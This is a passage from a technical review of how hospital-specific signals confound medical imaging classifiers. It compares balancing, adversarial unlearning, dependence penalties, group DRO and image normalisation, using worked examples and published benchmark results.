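In the largest test of balancing on pooled scans, Compton and colleagues (2023) repeated their 108 comparisons of one collection against two, this time with equal prevalence. They kept every image from the collection with the higher prevalence and dropped healthy images from the other. Because all diseased images stay, the fraction of the second collection that remains is the lower prevalence divided by the higher. For pneumonia, the prevalence is 1.31% at NIH and 6.82% in MIMIC-CXR, so about 19% of the NIH images would remain. For pneumothorax, it is 0.31% in PadChest and 9.25%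 in CheXpert, so only about 3% of the PadChest images would remain.

Adding a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 settings. Balancing disease prevalence gave higher accuracy than pooling without balancing in 45 of them, but the balanced pool also beat one hospital alone in only 33. In the other 14 settings, leaving out the second hospital gave the best result of the three options.

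Balancing was also a poor default where adding the second hospital had already helped, since the balanced pool did worse than the unbalanced one in 26 of those 61 settings. Compton and colleagues think the likely reason is that balancing discards data, and a further test supports this. When they fixed the training set at the original hospital's size, so that balancing no longer reduced the number of images, worst-group accuracy fell in 16% of tasks, compared with 27% when balancing did reduce it.

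For a given disease, balancing helped most where the prevalences were furthest apart, regardless of which hospital had the higher prevalence. A regression like their earlier one, but using only the size of the gap, predicted changes that correlated at 0.74 with the actual changes. Balancing a larger gap also means dropping more images, so the benefit of removing a strong association apparently outweighed the loss of images.

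Some of the benefit may come from raising the overall prevalence of the training data rather than from equalising prevalence across hospitals. In the running example, dropping healthy images raises overall prevalence from 16.5% to 30%, which lowers the likelihood ratio needed for a positive call from 5.1 to 2.3, even in a network that ignores the hospital. Worst-group accuracy was often very low in these experiments, probably because the networks missed many diseased patients, so a general shift towards positive calls would raise it. Lowering the cut-off of the models trained on unbalanced data would have separated the two effects. Compton and colleagues did not test weighting, though they expected it to perform much like undersampling after enough tuning.

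### Why a model can still use the hospital after balancing

In balanced data, the hospital alone does not help predict who is diseased, but it may still improve a prediction made from the image. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed how this can happen, and why balancing can fail as a result, in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*.

Suppose that disease makes an X-ray brighter and that A's scanner does too. The X-ray is bright for 90% of diseased and 60% of healthy patients at A, and for 40% of diseased and 10% of healthy patients at B. The developer balances the training data so that each of these four groups supplies a quarter of the images. The ideal scores are then as follows.

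| Film | Score if the hospital is unknown | Score at A | Score at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 65% | 60% | 80% |
| Dark | 35% | 20% | 40% |

A bright film from B is stronger evidence of disease than a bright film from A, because B's scanner rarely produces bright films of patients without disease. Suppose each film also has a metal token in the corner that identifies the hospital. The token alone doesn't help predict disease, since half the training patients at each hospital are diseased. But adding it to brightness raises the AUC on balanced data from 0.65 to 0.69, so training on balanced data still favours a network that uses the token.

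Researchers can check whether this does harm by changing the association between site and label in the test set, so that 90% of the diseased images come from B and 90% of the healthy ones come from A.

| Features the model uses | AUC on balanced data | AUC after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness only | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Brightness and token | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The model that uses brightness alone now does worse than guessing, because most of the healthy patients come from the scanner that makes films bright. This happens even though its training data had no site–label association. The model with the token can adjust for the scanner, so its performance drops much less. The failure here comes from using a feature that mixes disease and scanner effects in a model that can't separate them, so a model that identifies the hospital isn't always the more dangerous one.

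Puli and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. If the site adds nothing to the prediction in balanced data once a model's features are known, the best predictor from those features does at least as well as giving every patient the overall prevalence, however the site–label association changes. Performance is measured by average log-likelihood, and the proof assumes that disease and site produce images in the same way everywhere and that overall prevalence stays the same. Brightness meets the condition only when combined with the token. The guarantee does not cover features that fail the condition, and Puli and colleagues constructed a case in which a predictor trained on balanced data did worse than one that ignored the image. *Meta Learning not to Learn* (2025) likewise describes weighting as enough for a purely spurious link but not where the data mix the label with the unwanted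 variable.

Compton and colleagues used this theory to explain why balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The features of the atelectasis networks identified the hospital 93% of the time, compared with about 99% for other labels, so these networks had less information about the hospital to use in adjusting for it. This is consistent with the theory, but a difference in one label out of nine is weak evidence.

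Schrouff and colleagues tested the theory in a controlled experiment. They added a strip of red or blue noise to pictures of handwritten digits and trained networks to tell whether each digit was small or large. They then measured accuracy on pictures where the added features had no link to the label.

| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the label, not balanced | 71.7% | 38.0% |
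| Colour linked to the label, balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced for colour, but a second added feature linked to the label | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, but the colour depends on the label and the unwanted variable together | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked very well in the simple case, and a classifier could no longer decode the colour from the network's features. Balancing failed when a second confounder was present, and it failed completely for one group when the colour combined the label and the unwanted variable.

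They also derived conditions under which balancing is guaranteed to work. For hospitals, these are that patients with the same label show the same range of disease signs at every hospital, and that within a hospital, the parts of the image that depend on the site carry no information about the disease. A scanner that prints the same token on every patient's image meets the second condition, but one that changes how an infected lung looks may not.

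These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and partial success is common. On celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and perceived gender as the confounder, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.31 to 0.67, still well below the overall accuracy of 0.84.

Puli and colleagues used weighting first, then trained the network so that the site added no information beyond the network's features. They tested this method on a pool in which 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. An ordinary network was right on 89% of held-out images from that pool, but on only 37% when the association was reversed. Their method was right on 75% and 61%, respectively. They did not report results for weighting alone, so the gain can't be attributed to either step. Müller and Berens (2026) tested rebalancing alone in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning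 via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* and found that it worked better when they also trained the network to separate disease features from confounding ones.

Developers can use the weighting step when nobody recorded the hospital. Puli and colleagues estimated each weight from a four-pixel border of the X-ray, which shows no lung but contains some of the site signature. The model that estimates the weights must not have trained on the image in question. If it has memorised the labels, it will predict each one with certainty, all images with the same label will get the same weight, and the association between site and label will not change. Cropping out the border does not replace weighting, since an ordinary network trained on the cropped images still scored only 39% when the association was reversed.

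### Differences that equal prevalence leaves in place

The requirement that patients with the same label look alike at every hospital is hard to meet. Suppose hospitals A and B both have a prevalence of 30% after undersampling, but half of A's cases are severe and all of B's are mild. Mild disease shows as a faint shadow in 80% of cases, severe disease always shows as a dense one, and 20% of healthy patients at either hospital have a faint shadow for some other reason. A faint shadow is then twice as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones at A, and four times as common at B. The probability of disease given a faint shadow is therefore 46% at A and 63% at B, so a model can still improve its predictions by identifying the hospital, even though prevalence is equal.

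Balancing the labels can leave the disease itself unbalanced if the hospitals use different labelling rules. Suppose A used a rule as loose as that of Zech and colleagues' labelling software, and a third of its positive labels were wrong. A labelled prevalence of 30% would then mean a true prevalence of 20%. If B's labels were accurate, balancing the labels would make the disease more common at B, with odds about 1.7 times those at A. Weighting on the recorded labels can't reveal this difference, so the same readers have to relabel a sample from both hospitals by the same rule.

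Patients labelled healthy can also differ between hospitals, because the label usually means only that one disease is absent. An inpatient without pneumonia may have heart failure, drains and a portable X-ray taken in bed, while an outpatient without pneumonia may have nothing wrong. Randomly dropping healthy images does not remove these differences. It also does not remove associations within a hospital, for instance between disease and scanner when departments use different scanners.

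A model that detects several diseases has a separate odds ratio for each, so balancing the hospitals for one disease can leave the others confounded. Compton and colleagues trained a separate network for each label, which avoided this problem. In their collections, pneumonia is more common in MIMIC-CXR than in CheXpert (6.8% against 2.4%), but oedema, or fluid in the lungs, is more common in CheXpert (26% against 12%). Balancing for pneumonia would mean randomly dropping nearly two thirds of CheXpert, all from the images without pneumonia. CheXpert's oedema rate would change by a few points at most, so the oedema label would stay confounded. Weights specific to each label avoid this because they let one image count differently in each disease's part of the loss.

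### Matching patients and matching hospitals

Matching balances patient characteristics as well as disease prevalence. The developer groups each hospital's images by label and by variables such as age, sex and severity, then selects images so that each group makes up the same proportion at both hospitals. Severity can be matched only among diseased patients. Age and sex should match across all four groups (diseased and healthy patients at each hospital), because an age gap between diseased and healthy patients gives a model another shortcut besides hospital, as in the COVID-19 collections that used children for comparison.

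Matching can discard more data than balancing does. If B has only mild cases, matching removes A's 1,500 severe ones because they have no counterpart. Keeping A's prevalence at 30% then requires removing half its healthy images too, which reduces its 10,000 images to 5,000. The network never trains on severe disease, which any hospital would want it to catch. A developer might reasonably keep the severe cases and accept some remaining confounding.

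Matching on every variable also leaves few images in each group. Two sexes, five age bands, three grades of severity and two directions of the X-ray beam make 60 combinations, with an average of five diseased images from B in each. Developers usually avoid this by matching, within each label, on the propensity score instead. Here, that is the estimated probability that a patient with given characteristics came from A. Patients from A and B with the same score have, on average, the same mix of the variables used to estimate it, but they may still differ in unrecorded variables.

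Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pooling*, use "matching" differently, to mean selecting whole hospitals. In their theory, they represent each hospital by the average of its images' features. The procedure starts from a central point, admits every hospital whose average lies within a distance $\tau$ of it, recomputes the centre from the admitted images, and repeats. They compare this with pooling all the data and with choosing hospitals at random.

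With unlimited hospitals, all three methods settle on the correct average, but pooling and random drawing keep the extra spread caused by differences between hospitals. According to Roy and colleagues' theorem, matching removes this spread entirely. That seems too strong for a fixed $\tau$, because the admitted hospitals can still differ within that distance. Their result for a limited number of hospitals is more useful. One very unusual hospital can shift the pooled average far, whereas under matching the possible shift shrinks as the matched set grows. This is a good reason to screen out a hospital whose images are unlike all the others.

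But it doesn't address confounding by site, because the rule for admitting a hospital doesn't use labels. If A and B had similar scanners and nearly identical average features, both could be admitted despite an odds ratio of 14 between them. The developer would still have to balance prevalence across the admitted hospitals.

Roy and colleagues also did not vary disease prevalence between hospitals in their experiments. They selected individual images rather than hospitals, as part of a larger method that also changed the training loss. They tested this method on finding abnormalities in kinds of scan absent from the training data, using six datasets that ranged from brain MRI to microscope slides. Its AUC was higher than the best competing method's on chest X-rays (0.749 against 0.709) but lower on microscope slides (0.754 against 0.803).

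## Training the model to ignore the hospital

Instead of balancing the mix of training images, a developer can change the training objective to penalize the network for using information about which hospital an image came from. These methods require each training image to be labeled with its hospital, but the finished model needs only the image.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds a second classifier to the network. One part of the network, the feature extractor, turns an image into features. The disease classifier computes its score from these features, and a site classifier predicts the hospital from the same features. Training adjusts the extractor to help the disease classifier and hinder the site classifier:

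$$\min_{\text{extractor, disease classifier}}\ \max_{\text{site classifier}}\ \big(L_{\text{disease}}-\lambda L_{\text{site}}\big)$$

Each $L$ is a classifier's average loss, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. A training step has four parts:

1. Run a batch of images through the network and compute both losses.
2. Adjust the site classifier to lower $L_{\text{site}}$, so that it remains a good detector of any site information left in the features.
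3. Adjust the disease classifier to lower $L_{\text{disease}}$.
4. Adjust the extractor to lower $L_{\text{disease}}$ and raise $L_{\text{site}}$.

A gradient reversal layer makes all this possible in a single pass. The gradient of a loss shows how each feature must change to lower that loss. The layer sits between the features and the site classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back, so the extractor changes in a way that makes the site harder to predict.

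With $\lambda$ at zero, this is ordinary training. If $\lambda$ is very large, the easiest way to defeat the site classifier is to give every image the same features, which also removes the information about disease. A developer can't choose $\lambda$ by the disease loss on ordinary validation data, because those data contain the same site–label association, so the chosen value would be too small.

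The two classifiers' opposing objectives can also make training unstable. *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal* (Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete, 2021) reports a test of gradient reversal on brain scans from two sources, in which the site classifier ended up right only 7.2% of the time. The source could still be identified from the features, because swapping the classifier's answers would make it right 92.8% of the time.

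They replaced the reversal with a confusion loss. For $K$ scanners, to which the site classifier gives probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, this loss is

$$L_{\text{conf}}=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k,$$

which is lowest when every probability equals $1/K$. In each batch, they first trained the network on its main task, then trained the site classifier on the fixed features, and finally adjusted only the extractor to lower the confusion loss.

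### Penalties on statistical dependence

Other methods replace the site classifier's loss with a direct measure of dependence. One design splits the features into two parts, $z_1$ for predicting the disease and $z_2$ for predicting the site, and penalises dependence between them:

$$L_{\text{disease}}+L_{\text{site}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

Here the network learns to recognise the site, but is meant to keep site information out of $z_1$. A larger $\lambda$ separates the two parts more strictly, but may lose information that either classifier needs. $D$ can take several forms.

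To compute distance correlation, the program measures the distance between every pair of images in a batch, once in $z_1$ and once in $z_2$, and checks whether the two sets of distances rise and fall together. The true distance correlation is zero only if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, but a batch gives only an estimate of it.

Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, and it is also zero only when the two are independent. It is hard to calculate directly, so the usual method trains another network to distinguish real pairs, in which $z_1$ and $z_2$ come from the same image, from shuffled pairs. The better this network does, the more $z_1$ and $z_2$ depend on each other. The extra network makes training much slower.

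Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two distributions are. It is the largest gap between a function's average over one distribution and its average over the other, across a chosen family of smooth functions. A developer can use it to compare the disease scores at A with those at B and penalise the difference.

Müller and Berens used MMD differently, to compare the distribution of $z_1$ with that of $z_2$, which is a questionable measure of dependence. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ were exact copies of each other, they would be completely dependent, yet their MMD would be zero.

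### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) doesn't penalise site information at all. It divides the training images into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable values and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. In practice, the program gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses as training goes on. There is no penalty weight, but the developer has to set how fast the group weights change. The method gives up some average performance to improve the worst group.

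Whether the network still relies on site depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose the images in the running example showed which hospital they came from but contained no evidence of disease. If the groups are the two hospitals, the network can minimise both losses by scoring A's patients 30% and B's 3%, so it still relies on site. If the groups are the diseased and healthy patients at each hospital, a score above 50% at either hospital increases the loss for its healthy patients, and a score below 50% increases the loss for its diseased patients. The worst group's loss is therefore lowest when every patient is scored 50%, regardless of hospital.

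With real images, group DRO also raises the weight of groups whose images are hard to read or badly labelled, so it may not weight the four groups equally. Like ordinary weighting, it has little effect on a network that can fit every training image perfectly.

### Why predictions should not be independent of the hospital

Basic adversarial training pushes the model towards features, and therefore predictions, that are statistically independent of the hospital. When prevalence differs between hospitals, such predictions must contain many errors.

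Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this for groups of people. Suppose a model calls the same share of patients diseased at both hospitals, $r$. At A, the true share is $\pi_A$. If the model calls fewer patients diseased than are diseased, it must miss at least the difference. If it calls more, it must raise at least that many false alarms. Its error rate at A is therefore at least $|\pi_A-r|$, and by the same argument its error rate at B is at least $|r-\pi_B|$. Adding these gives

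$$\text{Err}_A+\text{Err}_B\ \ge\ |\pi_A-r|+|r-\pi_B|\ \ge\ |\pi_A-\pi_B|=0.27.$$

A perfect detector would find 30 diseased patients in every 100 at A and 3 in every 100 at B. To flag equal numbers at both hospitals, it would have to miss 27 patients at A, raise 27 false alarms at B, or do some of each. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 27%, so at least one hospital must have an error rate of 13.5% or more, no matter how good the network is. A program that called everyone healthy would have error rates of 30% and 3%, which add up to 33%. The best model whose predictions are independent of the hospital is only slightly better, at 27%.

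A model that labels an equal share of patients at each hospital as diseased also takes the hospital into account. More of A's patients are diseased, so a network that used only the lungs would label more of them as diseased. To make the shares equal, the model has to apply a stricter standard to A's patients, which requires recognising where they come from.

The same difficulty affects domain adaptation, in which developers adapt a model to data from a new source. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proved a similar limit for any method based on features that look the same in both sources. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) shows that when the label distributions differ, aligning the features more closely raises the lower bound on the total error.

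A penalty with a moderate weight may not make a network's features fully independent of the hospital. To illustrate, suppose the network can keep or drop each of two cues, one that reveals the hospital and one that reveals the disease, and that both classifiers make ideal use of what remains. The table compares the running example with a pool in which half the images come from each site and prevalence is 95% at one and 5% at the other. Losses are in natural logarithms.

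| | Prevalence 30% and 3% | Prevalence 95% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Most that the hospital cue can lower the disease loss | 0.075 | 0.495 |
| Most that dropping the hospital cue can raise the site loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Dropping the hospital cue always pays if $\lambda$ is above | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Keeping a perfect disease cue pays if $\lambda$ is below | 6.0 | 1.4 |

The last row has an upper limit because the disease helps predict the hospital. In the running example, a wide range of weights would remove the hospital cues and keep the disease cues. With the stronger association, the range is narrow and a developer could easily miss it. Real networks also have to learn to tell the cues apart, so the exact limits will differ, but the range should narrow as the association gets stronger.

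### Independence within each label

The remedy is to require the model's output to be independent of site among diseased patients and, separately, among healthy patients. A model that catches 80% of diseased patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones at both hospitals meets this requirement for its yes-or-no calls. It flags 31% of all patients at A and 12.1% at B, which is appropriate because disease is more common at A. A perfect detector also meets the requirement, so the difference in prevalence no longer forces the model to make errors. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) also considers equal error rates as an alternative to equal rates of positive predictions.

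The requirement still rules out the shortcut. A network that uses A's higher prevalence gives healthy patients at A higher scores than healthy patients at B, and comparing only healthy patients reveals this difference.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, explain when this is the right condition. Consider a model whose score would stay the same if the same patient had been scanned at the other hospital. If the label affects the image, as a disease does, then the score of such a model must be independent of site within each label. If instead the image content affects the label, as when the wording of a review affects how many readers find it helpful, overall independence can be the right condition. They warn that enforcing the wrong one can discard useful information or fail to remove the dependence. With $f$ as the disease score,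 their penalty for the disease case is

$$\lambda\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\text{MMD}\big(P(f\mid y,A),\,P(f\mid y,B)\big).$$

In adversarial training, a developer can get the same effect by training separate site classifiers on diseased and healthy images, or by giving the site classifier the disease label as an input.

Imposing both kinds of independence at once leaves nothing useful. If the detection rate (TPR) and false-alarm rate (FPR) are equal at both hospitals, the share of patients flagged at each is $r_s=\pi_s\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi_s)\,\text{FPR}$, so

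$$r_A-r_B=(\pi_A-\pi_B)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}).$$

The left side is zero only if prevalence is equal or if the model flags diseased and healthy patients equally often. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved this for features in general and extended it to approximate independence. At each hospital, the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates is at most $(\varepsilon+\rho)/|\pi_A-\pi_B|$, where $\varepsilon$ is the gap in flagging rates between hospitals and $\rho$ is the larger of the gaps in detection and false-alarm rates. The example above, with rates of 80% and 10%, reaches this limit exactly, since 0.189/0.27 = 0.70. Smola and Smola also trained adversarial encoders and encoders with an MMD penalty on income and reoffending data, and these mostly fell well below the limit.

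The remedy needs diseased and healthy images from both hospitals. In the running example, the comparison of diseased patients depends on B's 300 images, or 240 if a fifth are used for testing. Each training batch also has to contain enough of these images, which usually means sampling by site and label together. If a hospital has no diseased images, a developer can still require independence from the hospital among healthy patients. That may be enough if the scanner changes healthy and diseased images in the same way.

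As with balancing, patients with the same label must be comparable across hospitals. If half of A's cases are severe and all of B's are mild, a network that finds every severe case and 80% of mild ones will detect 90% of the cases at A and 80% at B, even if it ignores the hospital. Training would still penalize this difference, and the network could lower the penalty by missing some of A's severe cases.

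Independence within labels doesn't prove that the hospital has no effect on a model's scores. Veitch and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient, and *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) found that it implies nothing about how close a model is to giving the same patient the same score at either site.

### Early tests on brain scans and X-rays

*Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) tested independence within a label on real images, though the confounders were age, puberty and sex. In one experiment, a network was trained to detect HIV infection in brain scans from 122 patients and 223 healthy people. The patients were older on average, so the network could use age as a shortcut. The researchers trained the adversarial classifier to predict age using only the healthy people's scans, because HIV speeds up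 brain ageing and its effects would otherwise be mixed with those of age.

On a subset in which patients and healthy people had the same ages, balanced accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. Among the younger patients in that subset, the share of infections detected rose from 36.3% to 62.7%. Age was almost impossible to predict from the new features (a correlation of 0.12 with true age, compared with 0.95 after ordinary training).

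Their second experiment shows how much the results depend on the group used. The task was to tell boys from girls by their brain scans, and the confounder was puberty, which was further advanced in the girls. The table gives balanced accuracy on boys and girls at matched stages of puberty.

| Training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.3% |
| Adversarial, using everyone | 83.3% |
| Adversarial, using girls only | 84.3% |
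| Adversarial, using boys only | 88.5% |

Adversarial training on everyone did worse than none, as expected from the prevalence-gap argument. Restricting it to people with one label helped only when that group was the boys, who covered the full range of development. For hospitals, the group used for the penalty should therefore include the full variety of scanners and patients at each hospital.

In 2021, Dinsdale and colleagues used unlearning to remove real scanner differences. Their main task was to estimate a person's age from a brain scan, using three collections with 5,508, 813 and 452 training scans. Before unlearning, a classifier could identify the scanner from the model's features 96% of the time. Afterwards, its accuracy was 34%, about the same as guessing. On scans from 16 sites of ABIDE, the autism collection, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 6.4%, again close to chance.

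The age estimates improved as well, mostly because the main loss gave the three scanners equal weight. In the smallest collection, the average error fell from 2.89 years with ordinary training to 2.62 with equal weighting alone, and to 2.56 with unlearning.

Their experiments with confounded data are more relevant to pooled hospital data. They selected scans from two collections so that the age ranges overlapped by only 5, 10 or 15 years, which made age and scanner strongly associated. With a 10-year overlap, the errors were as follows.

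| Training | Error in UK Biobank | Error in OASIS | Scanner identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.66 years | 13.6 years | 100% |
| Unlearning on all scans | 4.20 years | 4.29 years | 56% |
| Unlearning on the overlapping ages only | 3.93 years | 4.04 years | 52% |

Restricting the unlearning to ages found in both collections is the continuous-label equivalent of requiring independence within each disease class. It gave the lowest errors at all three degrees of overlap. In another test, where sex was associated with age, unlearning sex using the whole dataset made training collapse after about five passes through the data, while using a balanced subset worked. Dinsdale and colleagues acknowledged that if the ages did not overlap at all, unlearning the scanner would probably remove information needed for the main task.

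The position of the site classifier also matters. In one network trained to outline brain tissue, attaching the site classifier to a middle layer left the scanner 100% identifiable at the final layer. Attaching it to the final layer reduced this to 51%. *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation* (2026) also describes earlier methods' unlearning at the middle layer as rather ineffective. Its method uses site classifiers at several depths and starts unlearning at each depth only after the classifier there has consistently beaten chance.

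### Müller and Berens's benchmark

These early studies each tested one method. In 2026, Müller and Berens compared adversarial training and the three dependence penalties, with and without rebalancing, on three datasets:

- chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the confounder was the patient's sex
- scans of the retina, where the task was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) and the confounder was a synthetic filter that weakened a narrow band of fine detail
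- handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the confounder was thin or thick writing

In each training set, 95% of images were aligned, meaning they had one of the two common combinations of label and confounder. The two labels were equally frequent, as were the two confounder values, so prevalence was 95% in one confounder group and 5% in the other. Rebalancing repeated images from the two rare combinations. The encoder reduced each image to four numbers, two for the task and two for the confounder, except in adversarial training, which used one shared set.

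The researchers tested every model on the original test set, a balanced set with no association, and an inverted set in which 95% of cases were misaligned. They also tried to predict the confounder from each image's task features, using the 30 images with the most similar features. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the AUC on the inverted set (×100) and the accuracy of predicting the confounder (%).

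| Training | X-rays: AUC | X-rays: confounder | Retina: AUC | Retina: confounder | Digits: AUC | Digits: confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 | 85 | 74 | 84 | 88 | 80 |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 67 | 90 | 80 | 97 | 84 |
| Adversarial | 64 | 69 | 93 | 76 | 96 | 59 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 72 | 61 | 92 | 65 | 96 | 55 |
| Distance correlation | 49 | 76 | 88 | 77 | 92 | 64 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 85 | 54 | 98 | 55 | 98 | 52 |
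| Mutual information | 85 | 52 | 97 | 53 | 98 | 48 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 84 | 50 | 97 | 54 | 97 | 52 |
| MMD | 49 | 82 | 82 | 88 | 91 | 72 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 77 | 60 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 98 |

On the X-rays, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.79 on both the original and balanced sets but did slightly worse than guessing on the inverted set. Rebalancing raised the inverted AUC to 0.84. Adding distance correlation gave 0.85, but results varied by 4 or 5 points between training runs, so this is no real difference. On the retinal scans, adding distance correlation raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 and made the results much more consistent.

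Distance correlation alone barely helped on the X-rays. The prevalence-gap argument may explain why. Two sets of features can't be independent if one predicts the disease, the other predicts sex, and disease and sex go together 95% of the time. Rebalancing removes this conflict. The argument doesn't explain why mutual information worked well without rebalancing. Training with mutual information took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

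The features could still encode the confounder when the AUC on the inverted set was good. After rebalancing, the digit network reached an AUC of 0.97, but writing style could be predicted from its task features 84% of the time, slightly more often than after ordinary training. With both MMD and rebalancing, the AUC was again 0.97, and writing style could be predicted 98% of the time. As with site probes, information that can be predicted from the features does not necessarily affect the disease score. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD separated the features poorly because it is sensitive to how they are distributed. A simpler possibility is that their version of MMD doesn't measure dependence.

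The methods made less difference when the association was weaker. On the digits, they did not help substantially until more than 85% of cases were aligned. On the retinal scans, they began to help at around 90–93%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70–85%, but adversarial training without rebalancing got worse above 90%, where the range of workable penalty weights should be narrow.

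### From sex and filters to hospitals

None of the confounders in the benchmark was a hospital. The filter is the closest to a scanner effect, because it covers the whole image and is unrelated to anatomy, but it was identical in every image that had it. A hospital leaves many traces, including contrast, framing and compression, and a network that can no longer use one may use another. Each of the three datasets also had a single labelling process, whereas hospitals may label images differently or differ in how severe their patients' disease is. These differences would make independence within each label harder to achieve, so the benchmark's best results probably overstate how well the methods would work on pooled hospital data.

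The benchmark's 95% association is also stronger than in many pools. Matched by odds ratio, hospitals A and B correspond to a benchmark setting of about 79%, and Mount Sinai and NIH to about 87%. At those levels, the benchmark shows clear gains only on the X-rays. The association exceeds 95% in the COVID-19 collections, where nearly all positive images come from one source.

In *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*, Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues (2025) pooled ten real collections of mammograms from different countries, extracted features with frozen foundation models, and trained classifiers on the features. The two tasks were diagnosis (healthy, benign or malignant) and grading breast density into four classes. The table gives the average F1 score across collections for classifiers trained on features from MammoCLIP, a model pretrained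 on mammograms.

| Training | Diagnosis | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pool | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Group DRO | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Adversarial training lowered the scores for both diagnosis and density, with the larger drop in diagnosis. The training did not separate scans by label, and diagnoses differed greatly between collections. In the Chinese collection, 1,640 of 2,742 scans showed malignant tumours, compared with 2 of 3,090 in the Lebanese one. If a model's calls of "malignant" were fully independent of the collection, its error rates on those two would add up to at least 0.60. This can't fully explain the larger drop in diagnosis, because density also varied widely between collections, yet adversarial training lowered the density score only slightly.

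Group DRO improved density grading and reduced the standard deviation of the results across collections from 0.17 to 0.08. But Germani and colleagues used whole collections as groups, which, as in the two-hospital example, gives more weight to difficult collections without removing the association between collection and label. The improvement is evidence that group DRO can help collections on which a model does badly, but it provides little evidence about whether group DRO reduces confounding.

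The tests also favoured ordinary training. A reviewer of the paper by Germani and colleagues pointed out that every collection in the test data had also supplied training data, so adversarial training may have lowered the score partly by removing the shortcut. An inverted test set, or collections left out of training, would have distinguished this effect from a real loss of diagnostic information.

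## Removing hospital differences from images and features

A developer can also correct the data instead of changing the training objective, either by making images from different hospitals look more alike or by adjusting the features extracted from the images. This takes less computation than retraining a large network, and it suits frozen foundation models.

### Matching brightness and colour

MRI scanners don't share a brightness scale, so the same tissue can have different values at two hospitals. The simplest correction, z-score normalisation, subtracts a scan's mean brightness and divides by its standard deviation. Histogram matching remaps the grey levels so their distribution resembles that of a reference scan.

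Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, tested whether histogram matching hides the site. They collected 1,880 T1-weighted brain scans, a common kind of structural MRI, from 41 sites. About 46% came from people with Parkinson's disease and the rest from healthy people. A network identified the site of 85% of held-out scans, both with and without histogram matching. Another network, trained on deformation maps, still identified the site 54% of the time. These maps record how much each part of a brain has to expand or shrink to fit a standard brain, and they contain no brightness values. When the researchers shuffled the scans into ten artificial sites, accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing.

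Histogram matching applies one brightness curve to a whole scan, so it can't correct anything that varies within the image, such as uneven coil sensitivity or geometric distortion. Distortion could also explain part of the 54%, as could errors in fitting brains to the standard one. Differences among the patients may explain another part. The deformation-map network identified the right site for 74% of healthy people but only 32% of those with Parkinson's, and disease status contributed significantly to the site predictions of all three networks. Souza and colleagues did not test a disease classifier, so it is unclear whether either kind of correction would make such a classifier rely less on the site.

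Pathologists face a similar problem with colour. Laboratories stain tissue with two dyes, and the shades depend on the recipe and the timing. Stain normalisation recolours each slide to reduce these differences. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) tested several versions of it on slides from over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection to which many hospitals contributed.

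Without normalisation, a network distinguished each site's slides from the others' with an average AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. Every kind of normalisation left the average above 0.85 for every cancer. Normalisation made the sites' average colours more alike but had little effect on texture. Converting slides to greyscale hid the site best, but it probably also discards information needed for diagnosis.

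Howard and colleagues then measured how much site information improved the performance of disease models. They trained networks to predict 58 characteristics, such as mutations, tumour grade and the patient's ancestry, and compared two kinds of cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation put slides from the same site in both the training and the test data. Preserved-site cross-validation divided the data into parts, keeping all of a site's slides in the same part and making the characteristic about equally common in each.

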